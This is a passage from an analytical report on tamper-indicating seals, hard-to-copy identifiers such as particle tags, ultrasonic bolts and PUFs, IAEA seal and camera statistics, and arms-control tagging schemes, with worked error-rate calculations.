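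These odds apply only if the sensor detects the intruder, because otherwise the secret stays intact. The seal also erased its secret if the battery voltage fell too low, since an attacker might drain the battery. The team conceded that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish battery failure from tampering. In a cask meant to stay closed for decades, a dead battery might leave permanent doubt about whether someone had tampered with it. The Time Trap would be unsuitable for such a cask anyway, because the inspector has to open the container to read it. Another prototype, for trucks, could be read from outside because it communicated by radio through the wall.

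The team built more than 20 types of anti-evidence seal, some purely mechanical. It rated the Time Trap's security as high, but called its ratings speculation because none of the designs was fully developed.

They seem to have remained prototypes. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, a later Argonne presentation by Johnston and Warner, names no adopter. Its list of problems with the approach begins with "Nobody is interested in better seals" and includes battery life, false alarms, the control of secrets and the extra work for users. The IAEA's newer seals use other approaches. The older EOSS uses part of the idea when it erases its keys, but it still follows the conventional approach of logging each opening of the fiber loop.

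### Nuclear safeguards seals

The public record on safeguards seals consists mostly of totals. In 2005 the team said it had defeated at least 20 seals then in nuclear use somewhere in the world. A year later it reported defeating 46 used for nuclear safeguards, and Johnston added that none had needed a sophisticated attack. These totals may include seals the IAEA did not use, because the team applied the term "nuclear safeguards" to countries' own security programs as well as to treaty inspections.

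The published summaries do not match defeats to particular safeguards seals, so outsiders cannot tell which of the 46 seals the IAEA used, whether a given defeat would have gone undetected when the seal was examined in Vienna, or whether the IAEA later corrected the weakness. The agency's public handbook omits the findings of its required independent assessments. Johnston and Warner list the IAEA and Euratom among their team's sponsors, so the inspectorates may know considerably more than the public does.

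The studies are also old. The 244-seal study could not have included the IAEA's Field Verifiable Passive Seal or its AUAS, which came long afterward. Belfer Center's *ICYMI anti doping seals can be beaten* states that seals and the procedures for using them have improved since the early studies, but gives no measurements.

There is a good reason not to publish working attacks on seals that are still in service, but secrecy keeps less from the host than from everyone else. The host has the seals in its own store and can examine their exteriors, and perhaps used parts, at leisure, while other treaty members and outside researchers must take the inspectorate's word. Johnston advised users to assume that the adversary already understands the hardware. Appel wrote in Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* that the public mostly encounters seals on things people are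 not allowed to touch, and so never learns how weak a seal may be.

In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner argued that the use of seals in many nuclear and other security programs is largely "security theater", which gives an appearance of security but does little to stop an adversary. They listed 25 warning signs, such as great confidence in a device, promoters with a conflict of interest, and not involving vulnerability assessors until the design is almost finished. By their count, 64 per cent of the signs often apply to a typical nuclear seal program, compared with 68 per cent for information barriers and 24 per cent for the rule that two people must be present near nuclear material.

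The percentages are less precise than they look. Johnston and Warner wrote the list, applied it themselves and did not test whether high scores predict successful attacks on devices they had not already studied. They describe the label as a value judgment and accept that others may score the same program differently. Several of the signs concern the promoters' attitudes, but a seal can be good even if the engineer who built it is enthusiastic about it.

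Their criticism of particular practices is better supported. Inspectors who have never seen an attacked seal are badly prepared to recognize one, and the packaging trial suggests that general experience does not make up for this. Johnston had also observed in 2001 that few seals appeared to be designed for disarmament.

Johnston and Warner did not want negotiators to give up on weak measures altogether. Even ceremonial seals can give inspectors a reason to enter a nuclear facility, where what they see and what the staff tell them may be more valuable than the seals. Johnston and Warner thought the danger comes when a government mistakes ceremonial measures for real security, or prefers them because they are easier to negotiate.

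## Experiments on identifiers that are hard to copy

Identifiers based on random physical patterns are meant to defeat counterfeiters, and they all work in much the same way. When attaching a seal or tag, the inspector measures an irregular feature, such as the scratches inside a metal cap, and stores the result. On the next visit, the inspector measures it again. The two measurements are never identical, because cameras blur, surfaces wear and reading devices sit at slightly different angles, so the inspector accepts the object if the measurements are close enough.

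Most published experiments on these identifiers measure how well a genuine object still matches its record and how often a different object matches by chance. Far fewer include a serious attempt to copy an identifier.

### Reflective particle tags

Sandia developed the reflective particle tag to identify treaty-limited weapons such as mobile missiles, but START relied on serial numbers instead. The tag is a patch of clear resin filled with crushed hematite, a shiny iron ore whose grains have flat faces. The inspector applies the mixture to the object, where it hardens with the grains pointing in random directions.

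Under a lamp, only the grains at the right angle reflect light into the camera, so the picture shows bright points on a dark background. Moving the lamp lights up a different set of grains. Pictures lit from several directions therefore record the tilt of thousands of grains as well as their positions.

Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, explained the design with four rules from a Sandia colleague, Don Bauder. Someone with the same technology can duplicate any pattern made to a specified design. Forgers can also duplicate any surface feature, at least at the magnifications practical in the field, and any two-dimensional pattern. A randomly produced pattern with more than two dimensions is the hardest to copy. To prevent lifting, the resin should stick so firmly that it breaks into small pieces when someone peels it off.

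Early inspectors compared instant photographs by eye. Tolk reported that experienced operators could match the prints very reliably but could miss a "constellation" that had moved slightly, as it might in a careful counterfeit. Sandia therefore turned to computers to compare the images.

Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, tested matching software on 4,932 images of 244 tags. The software finds distinctive features in two images and looks for a single shift, rotation and change of scale that lines them up. The score is the share of features that agree after this alignment. In about 1.2 million comparisons, pairs of images showing the same tag under the same lamp averaged 45 per cent, and all other pairs averaged 0.02 per cent.

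The extremes were much closer together. The worst genuine match scored 3.28 per cent, because the picture was out of focus, and the best false match scored 0.46 per cent. Any threshold between the two would have sorted every pair correctly. But with only 1,005 genuine comparisons, an error-free result is compatible with a false reject rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The team also chose the range of thresholds after seeing the scores.

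A more important limitation for a tag that also serves as a seal is that the software could not detect changes to a small area. If a tag covers the joint between a lid and a drum, an intruder might cut a narrow line through it and repair the cut, leaving most of the pattern intact. Gonzales and colleagues planned to subtract the aligned images to find such changes.

In *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (2010), Merkle, Horak and colleagues tested how consistently operators could read a tag. They removed and repositioned the reader before each of 1,543 readings of three tags. The equipment worked in 86 per cent of the trials, and every one of those readings confirmed the tag. Software errors caused the other 14 per cent to fail, mostly because the software could not read the serial number printed beside the tag's random pattern.

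The same team tested how well the tags stick. Samples of a new epoxy version usually broke within the epoxy before they came off the surface, as the designers intended. But on painted steel at –50 °C, the paint failed first, and someone who can remove the paint in one piece may be able to lift the tag with it. Changing the resin also means repeating the security evaluation, since the earlier one covered a different material. Merkle and colleagues were still working on how software could distinguish an accidental scratch from a cut.

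Sandia's established reader has to lock onto a frame around the tag, which some facility owners would not allow. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues built a reader that works from about 10 centimeters away, described in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (2014). In tests on two tags, genuine matches scored between 8 and 36 per cent, while comparisons between different tags scored practically zero. The team set the acceptance threshold at 5 per cent, which it called arbitrary.

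A handheld reader moves, so it has to accept grain angles within about 6 degrees, compared with 1.7 degrees for the docked reader. This makes each grain's tilt less informative, but the handheld reader detects about 12 times as many grains and resolves their shapes better. Using a rough formula, Smartt and colleagues estimated that it was about three times better at establishing that a tag is unique. They acknowledged that no formula gives an absolute measure of security, because security also depends on how hard it is for an adversary to replicate a tag.

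The public evidence on whether these tags can be copied consists mainly of their developers' assurances. Tolk wrote in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag and that the technology had undergone extensive adversarial analysis. The 2014 report also describes the tags as resistant to counterfeiting. Neither source describes the attacks that testers tried, how long the testers worked or how close they came to succeeding.

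### Ultrasonic sealing bolts

The European Commission's research center at Ispra developed the ultrasonic bolts that the IAEA uses underwater. Each bolt replaces an ordinary one on a container's lid. The patent *Sealing fastener with ultrasonic identifier and removal attempt indicator* describes the bolt's core, a stack of small steel washers with random notches, brazed together in random positions. The core is about one cubic centimeter in volume.

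The inspector lowers a reader onto the bolt. Inside the reader, a transducer moves in a small circle, sending out ultrasound and recording the strongest echo at each point. One revolution produces a curve, which the inspector compares with the one recorded at installation. Ispra's first prototypes, in the early 1980s, did not give repeatable readings. In the later design, the bolt's head ends in a cone that fits exactly into the reader, so the transducer always follows the same path.

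The same scan checks a thin metal bar inside the bolt. Starting to unscrew the bolt breaks the bar at a torque of about 20 newton-meters. Loosening the shank takes about 70, so the bar breaks before the lid comes loose. The notched washers survive, so the inspector can still identify the broken bolt. This was not possible with an earlier Canadian seal.

That Canadian seal, which used a randomly wound coil of wire, has the more informative published error rates. *Analysis of Ultrasonic Arc Seal Signatures from the NPD Fuel Bay Demonstration* (Brauneisen, 1986) reports on tests in a reactor's spent-fuel pond. The tests scored each seal by the correlation between its old and new signals, with 1 being a perfect match. The scores of genuine seals drifted downward early in the tests, then recovered and stayed stable.

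The first estimate, for an acceptance threshold of 0.7, was that one to three per cent of genuine seals would cause a false alarm after a year. With more data, Brauneisen lowered the estimate to 0.1 per cent, with a 0.03 per cent chance of missing a real alarm. A pond with 1,000 seals would then have one false alarm instead of 10 to 30. A short test can be misleading, since someone who had stopped during the drift would have expected the seals to become unreadable. The IAEA and its Canadian partners then ran a 16-month trial at a working power reactor, which Yellin, Aubin and colleagues (1988) describe in *Field Evaluation of a Sealing System for CANDU Spent Fuel*.

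Ultrasound can also identify a container that has no tag. Sweden plans to bury about 6,000 copper canisters of spent fuel, and any marking on the outside might start corrosion. Clementi, Littmann and Capineri (2018), in *Comparison of Tagging Technologies for Safeguards of Copper Canisters*, proposed reading the irregular gap that welding leaves between lid and canister. They considered this the only method in their comparison whose identifier nobody could reproduce, because the pattern results naturally from the welding.

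This conclusion calls for some caution because Clementi and colleagues were developing the ultrasonic method, and they based their argument on how the pattern arises rather than on attempts to imitate it. A forger might need only to make something that returns a similar echo, without reproducing the weld. They also rated particle tags as unsuitable for decades of use because the images degrade, whereas Sandia describes the tags as stable through years of service. Clementi and colleagues stated that no experimental results were available on how well any of the methods they compared would survive a harsh environment.

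Their newer reader can send its results to a control station by radio. In *Development of an Innovative Ultrasonic Reader*, they expected it to scan a canister's weld in one minute instead of four and to make the inspector's presence unnecessary. But an inspector who is not on site cannot see which canister the reader is on. The host could leave the genuine lid under the reader and move a different canister into the repository.

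### Laser surface authentication

Laser surface authentication uses the roughness of an ordinary surface to identify an object. A laser scans the surface, and sensors record how the scattered light fluctuates. The microscopic bumps and pits that cause the fluctuations are random, so the object needs no separate tag.

Buchanan, Cowburn and colleagues (2005), in *"Fingerprinting" documents and packaging*, tested the method on paper, plastic cards and cardboard. They could still recognize sheets of paper after crumpling them, soaking them in water, baking them at 180 °C and scrubbing them with an abrasive pad. They estimated that the chance of two sheets being indistinguishable was less than 1 in 10⁷², and typically less than 1 in 10²⁰ for the smoother materials.

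In 2011 the IAEA expected the method to produce fewer errors on its metal cap seals than comparing photographs, and it hoped eventually to check the caps on site. The agency has also used the principle on the steel cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride at enrichment plants. The cylinder's own surface is the identifier, so there is no tag to remove. A portable laser unit records the surface of each cylinder due for use in the coming months, and a fixed unit then identifies the cylinders as they move between process areas.

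Bauder's second rule, that forgers can duplicate any surface feature, applies to this method. The laser reads finer detail than the field equipment of 1992 did, which may make copying infeasible, but crumpling and baking the paper does not test whether it can be copied.

### An optical token

*Physical One-Way Functions* (Pappu, Recht and colleagues, 2002) described a new form of hard-to-copy identifier, a clear epoxy token about one centimeter square and 2.5 millimeters thick, containing tiny glass spheres in random positions. When a laser shines through the token, the spheres scatter the light into a speckle pattern of bright and dark spots, which changes with the laser's angle.

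The laser setting is called a challenge and the resulting pattern a response. An inspector can record many pairs in advance and use each pair only once, so that a host who intercepts one response cannot reuse it. Later researchers called such objects physical unclonable functions, or PUFs. Unclonability is the aim, but several PUFs have turned out to be clonable.

The team converted each speckle pattern into 2,400 bits. Patterns from different tokens or different laser angles differed in about half their bits, as two random strings would. Repeated readings of one token at the same angle differed in about a quarter of their bits, which is noisy but far enough from half to distinguish a repeated reading from one taken with a different token or angle.

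### Choosing a threshold

To make the choice of threshold easier to follow, suppose a device gives only 256 independent bits. Two unrelated devices have a 50 per cent chance of differing on each bit, so they differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8. If noise gives each bit of a genuine device's response a 10 per cent chance of flipping, the response differs from the device's own record in about 26 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.8.

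A threshold of 64 is eight standard deviations from both averages. The table gives the error rates for this threshold, a stricter one and a looser one.

| Accept if at most this many bits differ | Chance of rejecting the genuine device | Chance of accepting an unrelated device |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 64 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 90 | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

At a threshold of 64 bits, both errors are so rare that an inspectorate would never expect to see one. But these rates depend on assumptions that real devices may not meet. If aging raises the noise from 10 to 20 per cent, the genuine device will differ in about 51 bits on average, and the inspector will wrongly reject about one reading in 50.

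The bits may also not be independent. Neighboring spots in a speckle pattern tend to be alike, and Pappu and colleagues estimated that their 2,400 bits varied only as much as about 233 independent bits would. If the 256 bits in the example were equivalent to only 64 independent bits, the chance of accepting an unrelated device would rise from about one in four quadrillion to about one in 26,000.

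Even a correct figure for chance matches does not measure resistance to copying, because a forger does not pick devices at random. A forger who measures the original and builds a copy that gets each bit right 80 per cent of the time will differ from the record in about 51 bits. With a threshold of 64, which allows for wear in genuine devices, this copy passes about 98 per cent of the time.

Particle tags have the same weakness. The software of Gonzales and colleagues found 12,215 features in one image, so only about 400 would have to match for a score of 3.28 per cent. Placing enough crystals to produce 400 matching features under each lamp would still be hard, but much easier than reproducing the whole tag. This is one reason for Tolk's advice that inspectors also examine the tag under a microscope and take some tags home for analysis.

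### Silicon PUFs and how attackers cloned them

Computer chips also vary randomly, because no factory can make two transistors exactly alike. A physical unclonable function (PUF) on a chip can be read without a camera or laser, which makes it attractive for electronic seals and for proposals to identify AI hardware.

One type compares the delays of two electrical signals sent along nominally identical paths through, say, 64 stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals stay on their own paths or swap. The response is 1 if the first signal arrives before the second and 0 if it arrives after. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible challenges, so nobody could record all the responses.

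An attacker does not need to record them all. The final time difference is a sum of small contributions from the stages:

difference = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₅x₆₅,

where each x is +1 or –1 depending on the challenge, and each w is a fixed property of the chip. A model therefore has only 65 numbers to estimate. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, trained statistical models on simulated circuits of this kind. After a few thousand challenge–response pairs and less than a second of computing, a model could predict 99 per cent of new responses. A later study confirmed the approach on data from real chips.

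Designers responded by running several delay circuits in parallel and releasing only a combination of their outputs. In the 2010 experiments, each additional circuit made the attack considerably harder. But each one also makes the genuine device less reliable. If each of six circuits gives the wrong answer five per cent of the time, and the combined answer is wrong whenever an odd number of them are wrong, the device fails about 23 per cent of the time. Designers therefore cannot add circuits indefinitely, and later models learned larger combinations than the first ones could.

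Another response is to keep the raw answers inside the chip and use them only to generate a secret key. An attacker then has no pairs of challenges and answers to learn from, but the inspector has to trust the rest of the chip, including the circuitry that corrects errors and uses the key.

Designers often use a chip's memory to identify it. When SRAM, a common type of memory, powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors, and most cells settle the same way every time. The resulting pattern identifies the chip. But the pattern is fixed, so an attacker who reads it once knows the whole pattern.

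Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013), in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, made a physical copy of such a PUF. They modified a second chip with equipment that chipmakers use to diagnose faults, including a focused ion beam that can alter individual circuits, so that its memory produced the same response as the original.

The difficulty of attacking a memory-based PUF protects a bank card better than a treaty seal. The attack requires an expensive laboratory and skilled staff, and it has to be repeated for every chip. Newer chips also have much smaller features, and designers can add sensors or shielding that make the pattern harder to read. Attacking a bank card would therefore cost more than the card is worth, but a state may own such a laboratory and may consider a single undetected opening of a treaty seal worth the expense. Because the attack requires access to the chip itself,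 the enclosure around the chip has to show any attempt to reach it.

### Identifiers that surround a device or fill a room

An identifier that covers the whole enclosure could both protect the electronics and identify the device. Reflective particles are unsuitable for this on larger enclosures. Smartt and Gastelum considered it infeasible to read the particles' positions across a wall or even a large cabinet panel.

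In *B-TREPID*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2018) wrapped a device in a foil containing a fine mesh of electrodes. Electronics inside the foil first check the mesh for breaks and short circuits. They then measure the capacitance, or ability to store charge, between electrodes, which varies slightly and randomly from one foil to the next. The device uses these measurements to calculate the key that unlocks its software. Drilling through the foil changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key.

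This resembles Johnston's anti-evidence seals, in which a secret disappears when someone breaks in, but it needs no battery because the key does not exist while the device is off. The protection still depends on a threshold. The device has to correct small measurement errors, or a warm day would lock it permanently, but it might also correct the change caused by a small enough hole. In a 2019 follow-up study, the group made 115 covers from standard flexible circuit board and subjected them to environmental tests and physical attacks. The study provides more direct evidence about tampering than the particle tag papers do, although the designers ran the attacks themselves.

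Radio waves can monitor an enclosure without covering its surface. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues placed antennas inside the metal case of a computer server. Radio waves reflect off the case and every component, and the combined reflections change when someone inserts an object. The team used a machine to push needles into the case at precise positions. Under ideal conditions, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick at a depth of 16 millimeters.

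Inside a running server, moving fans and changes in temperature also alter the reflections. In a ten-day test under these conditions, the system reliably detected a needle one millimeter thick at a depth of 40 millimeters. The needle had to be ten times as thick and go two and a half times as deep, so a finer or shallower probe might escape detection in practice. The test was also much shorter than the three months or more between many inspections. Like a laser curtain, the system needs a protected log, because the reflections return to normal when the needle is removed.

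*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) applied the same principle to a whole room. The test room was a container holding barrels, antennas and 20 motorized mirrors. The mirror setting is the challenge, and the room's radio response is the answer. The inspector records the answers to many random settings during a visit and later, from another country, asks for the answer to one of them. The system could detect that a barrel had moved by a few millimeters.

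The mirrors are necessary because the host could otherwise record the room's response once, empty the room, and send the recording. With random mirror settings, the host would have to predict the response to a setting it has not seen. A host that collected enough responses might train a model to do this, as Rührmair and colleagues did with delay circuits, so the inspectorate has to limit how many measurements the host can make undisturbed, which is difficult in a building the host controls.

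For secret objects, the method has an advantage over a camera because it can check whether anything has moved without producing a picture. But its sensitivity could be a nuisance. If a worker repairing a lamp in the room nudges one barrel, all the stored answers may stop matching, and the inspector then has to come back, verify the contents and record a new set.

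## The operating record of IAEA seals and cameras

A worker can disturb an experiment by nudging a barrel. The IAEA has tens of thousands of seals and more than a thousand cameras, so it has to expect such accidents regularly. Its record therefore depends on how it handles doubtful results as well as on how often its equipment works.

### Deployment since 2009

The totals in the table come from several public documents. The 2009 figures are from the IAEA's equipment handbook, those for mid-2016 from Fournier, and those for 2018 from an IAEA brochure (2020). The 2021 figure is from an IAEA news report, and the 2022 figures are from *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the IAEA's annual report. The 2023 figures are from an IAEA fact sheet, those for 2024 from the IAEA's annual report, and those for 2025 from Xinhua.

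| Year | Seals | Cameras | Facilities sending data remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 28,194 verified | 1,133 | – |
| 2016 | more than 23,000 installed | more than 1,400 | – |
| 2018 | 24,800 installed | 1,563 | 137 |
| 2021 | 27,900 verified | – | – |
| 2022 | nearly 30,000 verified | 1,414 | 159 |
| 2023 | 26,000 verified | 1,376 | 165 |
| 2024 | 25,800 verified | 1,359 | 167 |
| 2025 | more than 24,000 verified | nearly 1,400 | – |

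Counts of seals installed and seals verified measure different things, because one seal may stay in place for more than a year and inspectors may check another several times. In 2009, inspectors removed 19,662 seals for verification and made 8,532 checks in place. The 2024 total also includes containment systems other than seals. Each year, some seals protect the IAEA's own equipment or critical parts of a facility, and the totals do not show how many protect nuclear material.

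The number of cameras fell by 13 per cent between 2018 and 2024, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 13 per cent. Coverage may not have worsened, because one newer camera can sometimes replace several older ones, and by the end of 2024 the IAEA could also use 411 cameras belonging to state or regional authorities. It is unclear whether the 2018 total included shared cameras.

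Remote transmission has grown steadily, saving inspectors the work of collecting data on site. At the end of 2024, the IAEA was receiving 1,927 data streams from 167 facilities in 32 countries.

### Availability above 99.9 per cent

The IAEA reported that its digital surveillance systems, radiation-measuring instruments, unattended monitors and electronic seals were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time they were needed between July 2024 and June 2025. Its definition is

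availability = 1 − (system failures / total system uses).

The figure does not cover metal caps or other passive seals.

The IAEA's formula for availability counts failures regardless of how long they last, whereas engineers often define availability as the share of time that a machine works. If each camera's three months between inspections counted as one use, 1,359 cameras would have 5,436 uses a year, and availability above 99.9 per cent would allow at most five failures. The availability figure would be the same whether each failure lasted an hour or the full three months. The published definition does not specify what counts as one use, so outsiders cannot convert the figure into hours of lost surveillance.

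The IAEA attributes the high availability to preventive maintenance, a modular design and redundancy (spare capacity that takes over when a part fails). For example, if each of two cameras fails in three per cent of inspection periods, and the failures are independent, both fail in only 0.09 per cent of periods. The pair would then meet the 99.9 per cent standard, which neither camera would meet alone.

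The IAEA's modern figure is hard to compare with failure rates for older equipment. It counts failures of whole systems and includes electronic seals and radiation instruments, whereas a rate for individual film cameras would count every jammed camera. A fair comparison would need the number of inspection periods in which each system lost its record and the length of each loss.

The inspectorate can learn of failures much sooner with digital systems than with film cameras. If a film camera jammed the day after an inspector left, the inspectorate would not find out until the next visit, perhaps three months later. A digital camera that transmits its status to Vienna can alert technicians the same day, although they still need access to the building to repair it.

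Remote data have been especially useful where inspectors could not travel freely. The IAEA says its monitoring systems have helped maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine during the war. Availability measures only how well equipment works while it is in use, so cameras that a host country has taken down, as Iran did with many in 2022, are presumably left out of the calculation.

### Inconclusive surveillance

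Surveillance is inconclusive when the pictures neither show a removal nor rule one out. The lights may fail, scaffolding or a parked crane may block the view, or a power cut may outlast the camera's batteries. All of these happen without any intent to deceive, but a host could also arrange any of them.

A camera that takes black pictures in an unlit hall is working properly, so the incident may not count as a system failure. An inspectorate could therefore have excellent camera availability and still lack useful pictures for some periods.

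How much a gap matters depends on how long a removal takes. In the earlier example, a removal lasts 30 minutes and the camera takes a picture every 15. A 10-minute blackout can spoil at most one picture, so the removal would still appear in at least one other. The inspector might not be able to tell which way the item was moving, but would know that something had happened. A 40-minute blackout could hide the whole removal.

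If the lights in a storage hall fail and the camera records only darkness, the inspector needs evidence that did not depend on the lights. A second camera in the same hall would also have recorded darkness. A metal cap seal needs neither light nor power, and an electronic seal with its own battery would have kept logging. If both seals are intact and no radiation monitor on the exit route registered anything, the inspector has good reason to think the material stayed in place. Without such evidence, someone may have to measure the material again.

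### Dual containment and surveillance

Dual containment and surveillance means covering one route with two independent devices. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved its use at a dry storage facility in Brazil.

When a seal and a camera are used together, a single fault rarely forces a re-measurement. If each gives an inconclusive result in two per cent of inspection periods, for unrelated reasons, both do so in only 0.04 per cent, or one period in 2,500. This is valuable when re-measurement would mean opening a thick-walled cask of spent fuel.

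The calculation depends on the assumption that the causes are unrelated. Fournier reported in 2016 that the IAEA was using about 2,000 COBRA fiber-optic seals a year, typically alongside metal caps to improve reliability. An intruder would need to defeat both designs, which is a real obstacle. But a dropped tool might break both seals, and an intruder could bypass both by cutting through the side of the container. Pairing a seal with a camera works better in this respect because the camera may record the cutting.

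A dual system of seal and camera can also make cheating easier if the inspectorate uses it carelessly. If inspectors accept a cask whenever either device gives a satisfactory result, a host could disable the camera, blame a power cut and concentrate on defeating the seal. To get the full protection of two devices, inspectors have to investigate each failure even when the other device looks fine, and watch for repeated failures in the same place.

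### Reliability is not detection

Availability figures do not include undetected deceptions, such as placing a photograph in front of a camera or opening and restoring a seal.

A seal that looks intact is evidence that nobody opened the container, but it is not proof, because laboratory attackers have defeated many seal designs. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the inspection would catch a real attack. The IAEA's public descriptions sometimes overstate this evidence. In its annual report for 2022, the agency wrote that verifying that a seal is untampered "proves that no nuclear material has been moved from a sealed container".

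A long record without detected attacks does not show how likely inspectors are to detect an attack. Suppose a state attacks one seal a year for ten years. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching each attack, the chance that they miss all ten is one in ten billion. If they have a 10 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance that they miss all ten is about 35 per cent. Ten years without a detected attack is therefore strong evidence against repeated attacks only if inspectors already know from other kinds of tests that their detection is good.

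### False alarms among 27,900 seals

Even good detection produces alarms that are mostly false when attacks are rare. Suppose that inspectors check 27,900 seals in a year, the number for 2021, and that one of them really was attacked. Suppose also that an inspection has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the attack and a 0.1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on an untouched seal. On average, there will be 0.9 genuine alarms and about 27.9 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is genuine is

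0.9 / (0.9 + 27.9) ≈ 3 per cent.

Wear causes about 31 in 32 alarms, so an inspectorate that accused a state after every alarm would usually be wrong, but one that dismissed every alarm as wear would never detect tampering.

The false-alarm rate makes a large difference, as the table shows for the same single attack.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
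| 0.01% | 2.8 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 28 | 3% |
| 2% | 558 | 0.2% |

The last row uses Johnston's rule of thumb that about two per cent of inspected seals raise doubts, and counts each doubt as an alarm. Improving detection from 90 to 100 per cent would barely change any of these percentages. Reducing false alarms helps much more, provided inspectors don't do it by ignoring real signs of tampering.

Satisfactory results also look more impressive than they are because attacks are rare. Even if seals could detect nothing, 27,899 of the 27,900 would still be untouched, and an inspector who passed every one would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

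These inputs are illustrative, and a real inspector would judge an alarm partly by what the seal protects. A state has more reason to attack a seal on a plutonium container than one on a cabinet of spare parts, so an alarm from the plutonium seal is more likely to be genuine and deserves a faster response.

### Following up an alarm

A second check can turn a weak alarm into useful evidence. Suppose a camera covers the same container and has a 90 per cent chance of showing a real intrusion and a one per cent chance of indicating one that did not happen. If the camera also indicates an intrusion, the chance that the seal's alarm was genuine rises from three per cent to about 74 per cent. If it does not, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. As with dual systems, this works only if the errors are independent. If a maintenance worker breaks a seal by accident, the camera will show the worker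 beside the container, and both devices will falsely indicate an intrusion.

An inspector in a storage hall may see only that a seal's wire has frayed or that its cap has an odd scratch. Laboratory staff who examine the seal can better judge whether a tool or ordinary wear caused the damage. They cannot tell from the seal whether anyone took material, so the IAEA has to settle that question with the camera record and, if necessary, a new measurement.

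Public documents describe the IAEA's follow-up in general terms. Fournier explains that where operators may attach and detach electronic seals themselves, inspectors compare the logged times with the operator's declared activities. When a radiation monitor records an unexpected change, inspectors look at pictures from the same moment to find the cause. If a question remains, the agency consults the state and takes further action as needed. According to the IAEA's brochure, this may mean adding follow-up work to its plan for that state.

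### What remains confidential

The IAEA's annual report for 2024 gives the number of seals verified but not how many raised doubts. The public totals do not show whether the agency deals with 28 doubtful seals a year or 500, how many it resolves with camera records, or how many require a new measurement. They also omit the number of inconclusive camera records.

The IAEA evaluates its own performance. Departmental committees review whether inspectors did the planned work and dealt properly with any problems, and separate teams re-examine the evaluations of selected states each year. But these reviews rely on internal documents, and the agency says the results go to senior managers in its safeguards department.

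The agency's governing board also receives an annual report on how safeguards worked. Governments discussed the report for 2025 in June 2026. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) draws attention to nuclear material in Iran and Ukraine that inspectors could not verify, but contains no figures on seals or cameras.

Nobody outside the IAEA can infer the condition of a particular seal from the agency's published conclusions about states, because each conclusion combines information from accounts, measurements, seals, pictures and other sources. In 2024 the agency reached a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. It reached none for the other 15 because their agreements, an outdated form for states with little nuclear material, suspend its right to inspect, not because equipment failed.

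A list of unresolved anomalies could embarrass a state that had done nothing wrong, which is a good reason for some of this secrecy, but overall totals would reveal much less about individual states.

An inspectorate could also directly measure how often its examiners detect tampering by having its own testers attack some seals, then mixing those seals into routine work without telling the examiners. If the examiners caught all of 300 such seals, the inspectorate could be about 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than one in a hundred attacks of the same kinds.

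## Identifiers and monitoring equipment in US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties

The IAEA mostly uses seals to check that nuclear material has stayed where inspectors last saw it. American and Soviet negotiators in the late 1980s, however, wanted to limit the number of missiles that trucks and trains could move around, and inspectors would never see all of these missiles at once.

Satellites can count missile silos, which do not move. Counting mobile missiles base by base does not work. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) gives an example in which inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. There may be 120 missiles, or inspectors may have counted some more than once because they moved between visits. Inspecting every site on the same day would settle the question, but would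 require a great many inspectors and reveal where every missile was, which could help the other side plan a surprise attack.

### How tags turn a limit into a ban

Fetter and Garwin proposed issuing exactly as many tags as the treaty permits missiles and attaching one to each missile. This in effect turns the limit into a ban on untagged missiles, so finding a single missile without a valid tag proves a violation, even if nobody knows the total.

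The following year, Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, showed how much this could help with sampling. Their example concerned tanks, because the chapter was about a planned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. A country may keep 20,000 tanks, spread evenly over 50 sites, but has secretly added 2,000. Each site therefore has 400 legal tanks and 40 illegal ones. Inspectors visit one site and check 40 tanks at random. Each tank they check has a 10-in-11 chance of being legal, so the chance that all 40 are legal is about

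(10/11)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.02.

One visit would therefore expose the violation 98 per cent of the time, provided nobody can copy the tags.

If the tags are only painted numbers, the host can paint each illegal tank with the number of a legal one at another site. Inspectors then have to find both tanks with the same number. Fetter and Garwin calculated that inspectors who visited two sites a week and checked a tenth of the tanks at each would have a 1.4 per cent chance per week of finding such a pair. They would need about a year to reach an even chance.

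Tags that nobody can copy are less effective against small violations. If the host had added only 200 tanks, the single visit would find one of them about a third of the time.

Inspectors also have to find mobile missiles before they can check them for tags. In an example from the 1989 chapter, a host country hides 100 untagged missiles in a large deployment area. Each inspection covers one per cent of the area and has a 20 per cent chance of finding each missile there. Four inspections a year would have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one of them within two years, however many missiles the treaty allowed.

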